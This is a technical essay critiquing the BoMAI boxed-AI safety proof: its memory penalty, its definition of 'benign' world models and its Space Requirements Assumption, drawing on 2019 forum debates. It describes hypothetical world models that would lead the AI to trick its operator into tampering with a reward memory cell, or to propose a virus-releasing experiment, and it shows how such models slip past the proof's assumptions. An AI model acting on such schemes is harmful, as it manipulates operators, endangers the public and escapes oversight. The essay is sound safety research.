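The theorem's conclusion does go further than Christiano's. His argument allows for a non-benign model that stays top-ranked forever, which could happen if its false predictions concerned only actions that BoMAI had no reason to take. BoMAI would never act on those errors. The Eventual Benignity Theorem rules out such a model, but this may not justify an extra assumption for someone who only wants BoMAI to stop pursuing power in the outside world.

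Cohen replied that the result shouldn't depend on BoMAI doing something dangerous first, and suggested letting the mentor control a fixed number of episodes at the start. These could last until the penalty had suppressed the memory-register models, but not until BoMAI predicted its own behaviour accurately, because extending the mentor's control delays BoMAI's learning about its own plans. BoMAI would therefore act for a while on a model that may be neither accurate nor benign. Cohen argued that BoMAI would have to be confused to be dangerous at that stage, as a self-driving car would, and he could think of no plausible model that was both dangerous and likely to be the leading one. He put little weight on this because he had taken months to notice the memory-register model.

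Christiano replied that Cohen was aiming for something stronger than the theorem established, and might not achieve it even with the special treatment of memory. Christiano thought the proof got rid of other things that resemble the memory cell only by letting BoMAI make mistakes until it stopped making them. Cohen disagreed, saying that every part of the proof was there to make off-policy predictions benign without anyone testing them.

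They were discussing a different proof, from the draft. There, Cohen and colleagues penalized computing time instead of memory, and the operator sometimes had to take a drug that caused amnesia before leaving the room. A memory-register model had to predict whether the operator would forget the episode, and it wasted computing time whenever the prediction was wrong. The draft also relied on three assumptions that the published version replaces with the Space Requirements Assumption. In one doubtful step, Cohen and colleagues inferred that a MAP model that becomes ever more accurate must at some point be perfectly accurate. Hutter's coin with the shrinking swings is a counterexample. The published proof needs only ε-accuracy.

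Christiano's main point still holds, since it depends on Hutter's theorem and not on what the prior penalizes. The published proof relies on the same trial and error to rule out inaccurate models. His worry about things that resemble the memory cell is now a doubt about the Space Requirements Assumption. That assumption covers all accurate non-benign models, however they model the reward, so the theorem deals with them if the assumption is true.

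For the published prior, Cohen's reply is stronger than the theorem's wording suggests. Models larger than μ probably never lead in any episode, so a memory-register model that needs extra memory to simulate the world accurately probably never causes BoMAI to attempt tampering even once. Trial and error can't prevent the first attempt, because it removes a model only after BoMAI has acted on it.

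This protection covers only models larger than μ. A memory-register model with a crude picture of the outside world might use less memory than the true model. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't apply to it while it is inaccurate, and a smaller β gives it a larger initial advantage. If it leads early on and predicts high reward for seeking power in the outside world, nothing in the proof prevents BoMAI from trying. As Christiano said, the model loses its lead only by mispredicting what happens.

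## How severe must the penalty be?

The Eventual Benignity Theorem requires a small enough β, but Cohen and colleagues never give a value. The proof of Lemma 1, which shows that models larger than the true one probably lose to it, gives enough information to derive one. Roughly, a single memory cell must lower a model's prior more than the entire length of the true model's program does.

### A value for β

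Suppose each rule table k has a probability p(k), and these probabilities add up to 1. The prior weight of table k with a tape of ℓ cells is then

w = p(k) × (1 − β) × β^ℓ

The factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to 1. This fits the original version of the paper, which does not specify the program factor.

Let the true model μ have table k and a tape of L cells. Lemma 1 pools all the models with longer tapes. Adding up their weights over every table and every length from L + 1 upwards gives exactly β^(L+1), so

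(weight of μ) ÷ (weight of the pool) = p(k) × (1 − β) ÷ β

L has cancelled out, so the answer doesn't depend on how much memory it takes to model the room.

The proof needs this ratio to be greater than c, where 1/c is the chance of failure in Hutter's bound. That requires β to be less than p(k) ÷ (p(k) + c), which is almost exactly p(k)/c. In bits, each cell must cost at least

log₂(1/p(k)) + log₂ c

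If each bit of program length halves p(k), the first term is the length of the true model's program.

For example, suppose that program is 100 bits long, so p(k) is 2^−100, and the acceptable chance of failure is 1%, so c is 100. Then β has to be about 2^−107. Each cell adds about 107 bits to the penalty, so a true model with 1,000 cells is penalized about 107,000 bits more than a model with an equally long program and no tape. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million adds only 13 bits to the penalty per cell. The length of the program matters much more, and a program for the real world would surely be far longer than 100 bits.

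This β is sufficient for the proof, but a milder penalty might also work, because the pool includes many models that evidence would soon eliminate, and the proof sums their weights even though BoMAI plans with only one model. Still, the condition can't be relaxed much without knowing more about the rival models. The Space Requirements Assumption allows a non-benign model that predicts perfectly and needs only one more cell than μ. If its program is 60 bits shorter than μ's, it starts with more weight than μ at every β above 2^−60.

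A larger memory gap between the true model and the accurate non-benign models would allow a much milder penalty. In the earlier example, the memory-register model needed 200 more cells than the true model. If every accurate non-benign model needed at least 200 more, β = 0.68 would be small enough, because the per-cell penalty would apply to each of them at least 200 more times than to the true model.

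The prior in the 2021 version needs a much harsher penalty because it counts internal states as memory, and one extra state adds only a tiny fraction of a cell. Take a true model with 1,000 states and two possible actions. Before the memory penalty, the machines with 1,001 states and the same tape together have at least 2^159,000 times its weight, but they use only 0.0014 cells more space. For the penalty on that extra space to outweigh their advantage, it must be about 110 million bits per cell. Machines that replace tape cells with states can come even closer to the true model's space, which raises the required penalty further. Some β is always small enough, so the lemma remains true.

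### Less memory may take a longer program

The penalty required per memory cell depends on which perfectly accurate program is chosen as μ. Lemma 1 holds for any of them, but the Space Requirements Assumption must hold for the one chosen. The table compares two invented programs, with c = 100.

| Accurate model | Program length | Memory | Price of a cell | Accurate non-benign models must need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
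| Plain version | 100 bits | 1,200 cells | 107 bits | More than 1,200 cells |
| Compact version | 400 bits | 1,000 cells | 407 bits | More than 1,000 cells |

If the memory-register model needs 1,200 cells, the assumption is false for the plain version. The proof then has to use the compact version, which nearly quadruples the penalty on each cell. The accurate model with the least memory may use elaborate tricks to save space. Each trick makes its program longer, and nobody knows a limit on that length.

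Nobody can compute p(k) for the real world, since that would require knowing the true model. Designers could guess that the true model's program has at most a million bits and set β to 2^−1,000,007. The proof would still work if they guessed too high, but if they guessed too low, they would lose the guarantee without finding out. For any given world, some β is small enough, but no single β meets the condition in every possible world.

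Later writing describes the same difficulty in training an honest system, which reports what an AI model knows, when training might instead produce an imitator, which says what a human would say. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that "without very careful adjustment", a prior that mixes speed with simplicity could favor the imitator, because the honest system might be so complex. *Musings on the Speed Prior* concludes that speed penalties are not full solutions if the honest system can be arbitrarily more complex than the imitator. Cohen and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty only because β can depend on the true model.

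### What a harsh penalty costs

A harsh penalty can make BoMAI take far longer to become accurate. At 107 bits per cell, a model with one extra cell overtakes an otherwise equal model only after it has assigned the observed history 2^107 times the probability that the smaller model does.

In the 1,000-cell example, the delay need not be long. Suppose the operator's characters take 8 bits each, and a rival with no tape guesses those bits at random. The true model can gain at most 8 bits on that rival per character, so it needs at least 13,000 characters, or a few pages of text, to make up 107,000 bits. But if the true model has a million-bit program and needs a trillion cells, it starts about 10^18 bits behind. Leaving rewards aside, an operator typing ten characters a second without a break would need about 400 million years to supply that much evidence. Smaller models would lead in the meantime,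 and some of them might be useful.

The guarantee about the mentor also becomes weaker. Cohen and colleagues square the probability of exploration in each episode, add up the squares over all episodes, and prove that the expected total is at most

η × (entropy of the prior) ÷ (prior weight of the mentor's policy × w(μ))

where η is a constant that sets how readily BoMAI explores. In the 1,000-cell example, w(μ) is about 2^−107,100. The total is still finite, but the bound on it is so large that it gives no practical assurance that BoMAI will soon stop needing the mentor.

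### Is any β both safe and useful?

In the 2019 thread, Wei Dai asked Cohen whether any β would make BoMAI safe and also intelligent enough to explain how to build a safe AI without such limits. They were discussing the draft, which penalized computing time, so their arguments apply only partly to the memory penalty.

Dai worried about the time penalty because simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer appears to take exponential time. If the penalty were harsh, BoMAI could never receive enough messages to rank such a simulation first. If it were mild enough for the simulation to rank first within a reasonable time, speed would hardly affect the ranking, and program length would decide between equally accurate models. A short program that simulates scheming agents might then rank first.

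Dai also considered the other extreme, where β is so small that the leading model copies random bits to its output. The same thing can happen with the memory penalty, because copying random bits takes no tape. Cohen agreed but said such a model isn't dangerous. In that model no action brings more reward than any other, so BoMAI has no reason to manipulate anyone. Dai thought there might be an intermediate range of β where BoMAI was both safe and useful, but knew of no argument that there was one. Finding it also seemed to require fine-tuning β, and trial and error wouldn't be safe.

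Cohen's answer was to start with a very small β, which makes the penalty harsh, and raise it until BoMAI becomes useful. Dai replied that without knowing how wide the safe range is, one might overshoot it. This objection is strong because an overshoot may go unnoticed. If raising β made the memory-register model the most probable one, BoMAI's predictions would look as good as before.

For a single rival, we can calculate whether any penalty is both safe and useful. Suppose the rival's program is 30 bits shorter than the true model's but needs 200 more cells. Keeping the rival behind then requires a penalty of more than 0.15 bits per cell. Suppose also that the evidence so far favors the true model over a very short program with no tape by 10,000 bits. If the true model has a 100-bit program and 1,000 cells, it can lead only if the penalty is less than 9.9 bits per cell, which leaves a wide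 range. But if the rival needs only one more cell than the true model, the penalty must exceed 30 bits per cell, and no β meets both conditions until the evidence exceeds 30,100 bits. A bigger memory gap therefore makes the dispute much easier to settle in Cohen's favor.

After reading the mathematics more closely, Dai raised another objection. BoMAI moves towards the most accurate model whatever β is, so Dai asked why the danger at a mild β wouldn't reappear later at a harsh one. Cohen replied that the penalty doesn't have to outweigh accuracy, only a harmful model's advantage in simplicity over an equally accurate benign one. Dai accepted this but asked why that advantage couldn't be large enough to overcome the penalty. Dai also suspected that a harsh penalty would make BoMAI pass through more models on the way to the most accurate one, giving harmful models more chances to lead. Cohen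 answered that in the proofs a single β works against all the harmful models at once.

With the published prior, the calculation of β supports Cohen on both points for larger models. A rival's program can be shorter than the true program by at most the true program's whole length, which is less than the penalty for one cell, and the pool includes every larger model. But the models BoMAI passes through before reaching the true one are mostly smaller, so the calculation doesn't rule out Dai's suspicion about them.

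Cohen also proposed setting β to a safe value and then gradually raising the minimum computation a model must use. Once BoMAI had seen enough for human-level performance to be possible, it would exclude every model that used fewer than a minimum number of steps per episode. The minimum would start at one step and rise each episode until BoMAI performed at human level. Cohen assumed that a harmful model takes at least some constant factor longer, on average, than a benign model based on the same rough simulation of the world. Under that assumption, multiplying the minimum by a small enough factor each episode should be safe, though Cohen added that the idea needed more thought.

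A floor on memory would stop rewarding programs for using less memory than the floor, but it wouldn't exclude them, because any program can have a longer tape than it needs. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and the memory-register model needs 1,200. With a floor of 1,100, the memory-register model is still penalized for 100 more cells than the true model. With a floor of 1,200, both get the same memory penalty, and the prior favors the shorter program. The designers would have to keep the floor below 1,200 without knowing that number. A floor on time has a similar weakness, since a fast program can waste steps.

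Cohen's remaining suggestion was to have BoMAI consider only models that take at most k steps per timestep, and to replace the true model in the theorems with whichever of these comes closest to the real probabilities. BoMAI would then reach its limiting behavior much sooner, although that behavior would be less intelligent. Cohen expected it to be intelligent enough for practical purposes once BoMAI was allowed more computation than a human brain performs, but called the argument "shady".

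The proofs fail under this substitution because Hutter's theorem requires the true distribution to be in the set, and the observations still come from the real world, whatever BoMAI treats as the truth. Suppose the operator reports fair coin tosses, and the two best models within the budget give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each toss multiplies the ratio of their likelihoods by either 3/2 or 2/3, with equal probability. This ratio rises above every level infinitely often. If only one of the two models were benign, the other would overtake it infinitely often, however small β was. When the true model is in the set, the ratio converges, and Lemma 1 depends on that.

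As a fallback, Cohen argued that if this reasoning failed, BoMAI with a safe β would be useless but not dangerous. This is plausible for a model that outputs random bits, but less certain for a small memory-register model that crudely represents the outside world, which a harsh penalty could keep ranked first for longer.

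## Which world models count as benign?

The theorem protects BoMAI only from non-benign models, however harsh the memory penalty is. Roughly, a benign model doesn't make an episode's rewards depend on outside events that the episode's own actions cause. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this statement contains a type error, because it treats a program's output as if it were an event in the world. Suppose the memory-register model computes that somebody will overwrite the cell next March and outputs a reward of 1.0. No real event in March caused that output, because the overwriting hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

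Reading the program's code might not help, since the code may have no part that a person would recognise as the outside world. Cohen and colleagues instead look for a quantity in the real world that behaves just like the model's rewards, and ask what causes that quantity.

### The definitions

The 2021 version builds up to "benign" in four steps:

1. A real-world feature is a function that gives a number between 0 and 1 for a state of the world. It may have no value for some states.
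2. A feature F is properly timed if, whatever BoMAI does, F has a value at some moment between each action and the next. F_(i,j) is the first value it has after action j of episode i.
3. A world model models F if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every timestep, its reward has the same probability distribution as F_(i,j) would have in the real world after those actions.
4. A world model is benign if it models some feature F for which no causal path runs from the actions of episode i, through the outside world, to F_(i,j).

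Cohen and colleagues do not define "state of the world" precisely. They say that defining such features mathematically would be an enormous project, but that their argument requires only that this be possible in principle.

The third step is meant to connect the model to BoMAI's behavior. If a model's rewards match F after every sequence of actions, then planning for reward in the model should amount to maximizing F in the real world. For example, BoMAI would try to please the operator if F were the reward the operator gives, and would try to change a memory cell if F were that cell's contents.

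This connection has a small flaw, because the definition considers only actions fixed in advance and ignores observations. Suppose the operator tosses a coin, types the result, and gives a reward of 1 if BoMAI's next message names it correctly. Any guess fixed in advance earns 1 half the time. An unrelated coin on the floor also lands heads half the time, so the definition counts an accurate model of this game as a model of that coin too. Yet BoMAI can win every round of the game by reading what the operator typed, and it can't influence the other coin. The definition should require the rewards to match after every history of actions, observations and rewards.

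### The true model and the memory-register model

The true model is benign because its rewards have the same distribution as the number the operator enters, and the operator enters that number while the door is shut. Outside effects of earlier episodes may influence that number. For example, if BoMAI's advice last week made the operator rich, the operator may enter higher rewards today. The definition allows this because BoMAI is no longer choosing last week's actions.

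The memory-register model should not count as benign, because its rewards match what a memory cell holds a year later, and outside tampering can change that. It does fail on this feature, but because the feature isn't properly timed, not because of tampering. The cell's contents a year later aren't part of the state of the world before BoMAI's next action.

Every feature that satisfies the timing rule also satisfies the causal rule, except at the last timestep of an episode. The door stays shut between two actions of the same episode, so those actions can't yet have had any effect outside. The door can open between the last action of one episode and the first action of the next, so a feature that gets its value in that gap could depend on what the operator did outside.

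The May 2019 draft by Cohen and colleagues had no timing rule. Without that rule, the memory-register model fails for the intended reason, which is that its feature depends on outside events. It's therefore more charitable to read the published definition as if a feature could also get its value later.

### A model that ignores Finnish

Suppose the operator can read Finnish, but BoMAI and the mentor only ever write in English. The true model uses 1,000 memory cells, 100 of which describe how the operator would respond to Finnish. A smaller model uses only the other 900 and predicts a reward of 0 for any message in Finnish. This model predicts perfectly on-policy but is wrong off-policy, because the operator would reward a good answer in Finnish.

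This model is harmless. It gives BoMAI no reason to write in Finnish or to affect anything outside the room. A good definition should count it as benign.

The published definition counts the model that ignores Finnish as benign, but only by using a strange feature, "the operator's reward, or 0 if the message was in Finnish". The definition allows this feature because it is a function of what is in the room and its value is settled before the door opens. But Cohen and colleagues may have had more ordinary features in mind. They remark that a non-benign model "may not model anything recognizable at all", which suggests that a feature should be something a person would recognise. If the strange feature doesn't count, no feature matches the model, and it is non-benign.

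### The action-filtering model

In the 2019 thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a model that also predicts wrong rewards for untried actions, but whose errors serve a purpose. It predicts correctly for every action the mentor might take. For other actions, it can predict any reward, as long as its prediction is correct for the action it rates highest.

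The table shows how this works, with invented numbers.

| BoMAI's action | Might the mentor take it? | Real reward | Reward the filtering model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a sound proposal | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Propose a safe and promising experiment | No | 0.8 | 0 |
| Propose an experiment that would release a dangerous virus | No | 0.7 | 0.7 |

BoMAI proposes the third action, expects 0.7 and gets 0.7, so the model loses no weight. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor takes the action in the second row, so its false 0 is never discovered. Shah pointed out that such a model can get BoMAI to take any action that is at least as good as the mentor's best one. This would be bad if the program contained an optimizer with malicious goals. Shah thought it not implausible that the model would keep the highest weight forever. The model could save computation by rejecting actions that don't suit its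 goals without working out what the operator would do.

Cohen replied that this is a set of models, one for each way of choosing which action to present as the best. If the choice depends on what the actions do in the outside world, the model's rewards depend on outside events, and the draft's assumptions exclude it. Otherwise, the model is benign. Cohen added that savings on untried actions don't matter, because only on-policy computation counts.

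Shah wasn't sure that this covered the case. The model's rewards are correct except for the zeros, which Shah argued don't causally depend on outside events. Shah suggested that Cohen was thinking of models that might give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas this model itself has malicious goals and is manipulating BoMAI. In a later edit, Shah withdrew the objection and agreed with Cohen that the harmful versions were "memory-based" in the draft's sense, meaning that their rewards match a feature that depends on outside events.

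Under the published definition, Shah's original objection looks right. A filtering model has to output its rewards before any outside consequences occur, so it can only use a forecast, which depends on the text of the message and the state of the world when the episode began. The virus, if it escapes at all, escapes months after the model has output 0.7. The model's rewards therefore match a feature whose value is determined inside the room, namely "the operator's reward if a certain calculation approves the message, and otherwise 0".

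Cohen's reply implicitly uses a different feature, such as "the operator's reward if a virus later escapes, and otherwise 0", which does depend on outside events. If the forecasts are reliable, the two features have the same distribution. The definition requires only one suitable feature, so the filtering model counts as benign even when it selects actions for their effects on the outside world.

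Cohen's point about savings doesn't apply to the published prior either. The draft penalized computing time, and a model spends no time on an action that is never taken. But the published prior penalizes memory, and a model that can predict the operator's response to Finnish must keep that information in memory during the episode, even if nobody writes any Finnish. Ignoring untried actions can therefore reduce a model's penalty.

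### A feature for every model

The same trick works for every world model. This argument appears in neither the papers nor the thread, but it follows from the wording of the definition.

The computer in the room stores every past action, observation and reward, because BoMAI needs them to update its beliefs. The room also contains random noise, such as the motion of air molecules. Take any world model ν, and convert the position of one molecule into a number u that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then define

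F = the smallest reward r for which P_ν(next reward ≤ r | stored history) ≥ u

For example, suppose that after a certain history, ν gives a 70% chance of a reward of 0.2 and a 30% chance of 0.8. F is 0.2 if u is at most 0.7, and otherwise 0.8. The formula exactly matches ν's probabilities for this history and every other.

F passes every test in the definition:

- It is a function of the state of the world.
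- It has a value as soon as the computer has stored BoMAI's latest action, so it is properly timed.
- It has the same distribution as ν's rewards.
- It depends only on the computer's records and a molecule in the room. While the door is shut, no outside effect of the current episode's actions can reach either of them.

So ν is benign, whatever ν is.

If ν is the memory-register model, F is 1.0 whenever the latest message would trick the operator into having the cell altered. Computing F would mean simulating the world for a year, but a function only needs a value for each state, even if nobody computes it. BoMAI sends the manipulative message because the memory-register model predicts 1.0 for it, whether we describe that 1.0 as the future contents of a memory cell or as a peculiar score for texts.

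Two technical problems could make a dangerous model non-benign, but neither is a satisfying reason to exclude it, because neither has anything to do with why it is dangerous. First, the definition requires the distributions to match exactly. If the room has only finitely many configurations, as the argument for a bounded tape assumes, then u can take only finitely many values, and F might not be able to reproduce a probability of exactly one third. This problem doesn't arise for a model whose rewards involve no randomness. Second, F needs the stored history to be intact, and some sequences of actions would lead somebody to erase it.

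If every model is benign, the Space Requirements Assumption is true because there are no non-benign models to violate it. The Eventual Benignity Theorem is then true for every β, but it gives no information about what BoMAI will try to do.

The proof that larger models probably lose to the true one is unaffected, because it is only about memory. If the memory-register model needs more cells than the true model, the prior still penalizes it. But the theorem no longer shows that whichever accurate models remain will be safe.

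### The No Grue assumption

In the May 2019 draft, Cohen and colleagues defined features just as loosely, as any function from configurations of the real world to rational numbers. A contrived feature would therefore have made every model benign there too. But their proof used two extra assumptions to find an ordinary feature that matched the model, which was more than the definition required.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a puzzle about learning from experience. In the draft's version, something is grue if it is green before some future time and blue from then on. Every green thing we have seen is also grue, so why should we expect green things to stay green? Off-policy predictions raise the same puzzle. "The operator's reward" and "the operator's reward, or 0 if the message was in Finnish" fit the evidence equally well if nobody ever writes in Finnish.

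Under the No Grue Assumption, a model that runs noticeably different procedures for different actions or at different times has less prior weight than a model that uses one of those procedures throughout, provided the penalty is harsh enough. Two procedures are similar enough if the same short English sentence approximately describes both without control flow, meaning instructions like "if" or "until" that switch between procedures. For example, "how many people live there" works for both cities and planets. The argument for the assumption is that a Turing machine needs extra states to switch between procedures efficiently.

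The Real-World Simulation Assumption holds that, for any model that is accurate on-policy, the only such sentence describing its on-policy behavior is that it simulates some real-world feature X, where X has so far matched the operator's reward.

Together, the assumptions cover actions BoMAI doesn't take. Suppose an accurate model simulates X for the actions BoMAI takes but does something noticeably different for the others. By the No Grue Assumption, a second model that simulates X for all actions has more prior weight. Both models make the same predictions about everything that happens, so the second keeps more posterior weight and the first can never be the MAP model. The MAP model must therefore simulate X for all actions. If X doesn't depend on the episode's outside effects, the model is benign; otherwise, the draft's assumption about wasted computing time rules it out.

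This argument would have excluded both the model that ignores Finnish and the filtering model, since each makes an exception for certain actions. It would also have excluded the feature built from a molecule and a stored history, because no short English sentence describes that feature.

Commenters in the 2019 thread questioned both assumptions. One, who named the No Grue Assumption, doubted that any universal Turing machine could satisfy it in its original form. Cohen suggested a machine that first translates each program's description into English and then decides what to run from the English. Cohen also noted that the assumption need only hold for accurate models, and that English is very good at describing events arising from human civilization.

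A commenter came close to the problem of contrived features by asking whether real-world features are "dense", so that one could find features arbitrarily close to the operator's reward, and whether this would break the Real-World Simulation Assumption. Cohen agreed that one could but said the assumption would survive, because there are only finitely many short English sentences. That answer depends on a limit on sentence length, which the published definition doesn't have. In February 2020, Cohen added a note to the thread calling the No Grue Assumption obsolete, since the argument now relied on the Space Requirements Assumption.

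### Would natural features repair the definition?

The obvious fix is to restore the limit and count only natural features, meaning those that a short English sentence without control flow can describe. The table compares the results, again allowing a feature to get its value later.

| World model | If any function counts as a feature | If only natural features count |
|---|---|---|
| True model | Benign | Benign |
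| Memory-register model | Benign | Non-benign |
| Model that ignores Finnish | Benign | Non-benign |
| Action-filtering model | Benign | Non-benign |

The repair classifies the memory-register model and the filtering model correctly. But it also classifies the model that ignores Finnish as non-benign. That model is perfectly accurate on-policy and uses only 900 cells, while the true model uses 1,000, so it is a counterexample to the Space Requirements Assumption. The theorem would no longer apply, even to the models it was meant to exclude.

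The assumption seems to be either empty or false. If any function counts as a feature, no model can violate it. If only natural features count, a model can violate it by leaving out information that matters only for untried actions. It seems a model could leave out a language that nobody uses, or a childhood memory that only one question would bring up, unless the smallest true model had to track every particle in the room whatever BoMAI wrote.

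Adding the No Grue Assumption to the published version wouldn't help, because it conflicts with a harsh memory penalty. The exception for Finnish may require a few extra machine states, but it uses 100 fewer cells. As β shrinks, this difference in memory eventually outweighs any fixed penalty in the program factor. The model with the exception then has more prior weight than the true model, whereas the No Grue Assumption requires the reverse. Making β larger doesn't easily resolve the conflict, because the proof that larger models probably lose needs β to be small.

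A more lenient definition might accept a model if it matches the operator's reward on-policy and, for anything else, never predicts more than the operator would give. The model that ignores Finnish would pass. The memory-register model would fail, because it predicts 1.0 for a trick the operator would reward with only 0.3. But a model that predicts 0.1 for every Finnish message would also fail if the operator gave nothing for Finnish gibberish. That model is as harmless as the one that ignores Finnish and could be as small, so the Space Requirements Assumption would still be false.

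The lenient definition would also accept the action-filtering model, since its only errors are zeros. The model that ignores Finnish makes the same kind of error, but it does so because it has dropped some information to save memory, whereas the action-filtering model rejects actions according to their effects on the world. In the draft, Cohen and colleagues argue that power is unlikely to arise by chance if nothing selects for it. That would be a good reason to trust the model that ignores Finnish and not the action-filtering model. However, applying the argument requires knowing what happens inside each program, and a definition that treats world models as black boxes compares only their outputs.

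## Does modelling the outside world take more memory?

A model that simulates the outside world accurately probably needs extra memory. Known tricks for saving memory would reduce the extra amount, but they help less in BoMAI's machine than elsewhere. But the Space Requirements Assumption covers every accurate non-benign model, including those with only a crude picture of the outside world. Some of those could be smaller than the true model.

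### The intuition in three premises

Cohen and colleagues support the assumption with an intuition and suggest that somebody might be able to derive it from other reasonable assumptions. The intuition has three premises:

1. Any accurate model has to track the room during the episode.
2. The true model can leave outside events until the episode ends, but a non-benign model can't.
3. Tracking both at once takes more cells than tracking the room.

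The first premise is mostly right. The operator's latest message isn't enough to predict the next one, because the operator may be getting tired, or may remember something BoMAI wrote an hour ago. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) calls memory "a theoretical necessity" when observations reveal only part of a situation. But a model needs only the details that affect its predictions. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) point out that a simulated world for testing a simple robot can leave out the planet's quantum physics, because the robot could never notice. BoMAI's models can also drop anything that matters only for actions nobody takes, as the 900-cell model does by ignoring Finnish.

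The first half of the second premise follows from the locked door. The second half is true when the model writes the reward, but the model can do much of the computation earlier, between episodes, when it has unlimited time and memory. It could simulate the coming year in thousands of variations and copy only a short conclusion to the bounded tape, such as "the operator's colleague has access to the computer and will do any favor". During the episode, the model needs memory cells only for conclusions that could change that episode's rewards.

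How many extra cells the third premise implies therefore depends on how good the model's picture of the outside world has to be.

### A crude picture may be enough

Suppose only the operator's mood varies in the room, and it is either good or bad, so one bit can record it. Outside the room, a guard may or may not be watching the computer, and recording that takes another bit. The memory-register model, in which reward is what the computer's memory later holds, has a careful version and a crude one.

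| Model | What it tracks during the episode | Bits | Reward predicted for honest answers | Reward predicted for tricking the operator into tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | Mood | 1 | Correct | Whatever the operator would give |
| Careful memory-register model | Mood and guard | 2 | Correct | 1.0 if there is no guard |
| Crude memory-register model | Mood | 1 | Correct | Always 1.0 |

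The careful version fits the intuition. The crude version is wrong about the guard, but this doesn't make it less accurate as long as nobody tries the trick. The crude version violates the assumption because it uses only as many bits as the true model, when the assumption requires it to use more.

The crude version needs a rule for recognizing the trick, which may take a few cells or internal states, but it can make up for these by leaving out something else. If it also ignores Finnish, it might need only 905 cells, compared with the true model's 1,000. It predicts perfectly as long as everybody writes honest English. If it ever ranked first, BoMAI would try to tamper.

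This example counts more strongly against the assumption than the harmless model that ignores Finnish, because no sensible definition of "benign" could include the 905-cell model.

The intuition works better if we compare a harmful model with a harmless one that takes the same shortcuts. Removing the rule about the trick from the 905-cell model leaves a harmless 900-cell model. A revised assumption might therefore require every accurate harmful model to use more memory than the smallest accurate harmless one. The proof that larger models probably lose compares them with the true model, but a harmless model could replace the true model there if it gave the same probability to everything that happened. This version of the assumption doesn't appear in the papers or the 2019 thread.

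### An operator who thinks about the future

Commenters in the 2019 thread also questioned the draft's assumption that memory-register models waste computing time on simulations that a benign model could skip.

Joe Collman pointed out that these simulations might not be wasted, because one way to understand the operator's mind is to simulate what the operator does after leaving the room. A memory-register model has to simulate that anyway, so it could use the result twice and need not be slower than a benign model. Collman thought that Cohen would have to assume that simulating the outside future never helps to predict rewards, which he considered a lot of hand-waving.

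David Krueger added that operators choose their replies partly by imagining what will happen afterwards. A detailed model could simulate the operator's brain, including the imagined future, but a rougher model might do better to simulate the future itself.

Cohen replied that the two calculations can overlap, as long as they don't overlap perfectly. If some shorter calculation gives the same predictions, the memory-register model still wastes some time. Cohen accepted that a rough memory-register model could use the same calculation for the operator's imagined future and the real one. But the operator won't imagine everything in the outside world that affects later episodes, so some extra work would remain.

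Cohen wanted to derive this from the general principle that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but couldn't find a way to formalize it. Collman suspected that the principle is false in general. In a fractal world, one course of events might contain every detail of the other. Ruling this out would probably require specific assumptions about physics.

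Cohen's reply is weaker when the penalty is on memory. Every step of a calculation adds to the total time, but a program can reuse cells, so the memory it needs is the most it uses at any one moment. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells to work out the operator's reply, and 300 of them hold intermediate results that it can discard afterward. If a memory-register model can forecast the coming year in 300 cells, it can reuse those cells after working out the reply, so it needs no more tape than the true model.

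Exact solutions to small problems show how memory needs vary. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) finds the least memory needed to imitate an expert in some small corridor tasks. The minimum is 0, 1, 2 and 1 bits at successive steps, so a program with two bits of memory has some to spare at every step but one. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) studies a class of decision problems in which what must be remembered depends on the observation. The number of memory symbols required is the largest number needed for any one observation, not the sum, because the same symbol can mean different things after different observations.

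Spare cells help only with calculation, though. Facts about the outside world must stay on the bounded tape for as long as the model might need them, because the machine can't read them from the unbounded tape during an episode.

The overlap that Collman and Krueger described does help the memory-register model here. The operator's beliefs and plans are in the room, and the true model has to store any that affect the operator's replies. If the operator has decided to ask a colleague to alter the memory cell, a memory-register model's description of the operator may already include that plan. The model needs extra storage only for outside facts missing from that description.

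### A machine with no tape

Under the original prior, a memory-register model can avoid the penalty on its 200 extra bits by storing them in its internal states. The same method can remove the bounded tape entirely, which seriously affects the assumption. The argument below is based on the definitions and doesn't appear in the papers or the thread.

Take any world model with S states and ℓ cells. The tape can hold 2^ℓ different strings, and its head can be in any of ℓ positions. Now build a second machine with one state for every combination of old state, string and head position. It has

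S × ℓ × 2^ℓ states

and makes exactly the same predictions with ℓ = 0. Between episodes it can still use the unbounded tape. If the original has 1,000 cells, the second machine has more than 10^304 states. That number is absurd but finite, and BoMAI's set of models includes every finite rule table.

A machine with no tape can therefore hold the whole room in its states, or the room and any finite description of the outside world. Every model in BoMAI's set has a bounded tape of finite length, so every one of them has a tapeless twin, including the memory-register models. (If the rules require at least one cell, each twin has one cell and the argument is the same.)

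The original assumption requires every accurate non-benign model to use more tape than the true model. A tapeless model can't do this, so the assumption is false if BoMAI's set contains even one that is accurate and non-benign.

Making β smaller doesn't help, because the tapeless models' share of the prior weight approaches 100% as β approaches 0. The memory penalty is the same for all of these models, so the relative weight of the true model's twin and the memory-register model's twin depends only on the program factor. The penalty was supposed to prevent this dependence.

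At a realistic β, the twins matter if the program factor falls with the length of a rule table's shortest description. A twin's description is then only slightly longer than the original's, because it can be the original's description plus an instruction to build the tape into the states. If this instruction adds 40 bits, and each cell carries a penalty of 107 bits as in the earlier example, the twin of a 1,000-cell true model starts almost 107,000 bits ahead of the original. The twin of a 1,200-cell memory-register model gains even more, and the 200-cell difference between the two models disappears.

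If the program factor instead falls with the number of states, the twins could lead only if β were extremely small. The memory penalty might then work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't prove it, because its assumption would be false.

The 2021 version repairs this by defining space as ℓ + log₂ S. The twin's space is then

log₂ S + ℓ + log₂ ℓ

which is log₂ ℓ more than the original's, or about 10 more for 1,000 cells. Removing the tape no longer saves anything. The small difference arises because a machine can store some information in the position of its tape head, which the 2021 formula doesn't count. Penalizing the logarithm of the total number of configurations, including head positions, would count that too.

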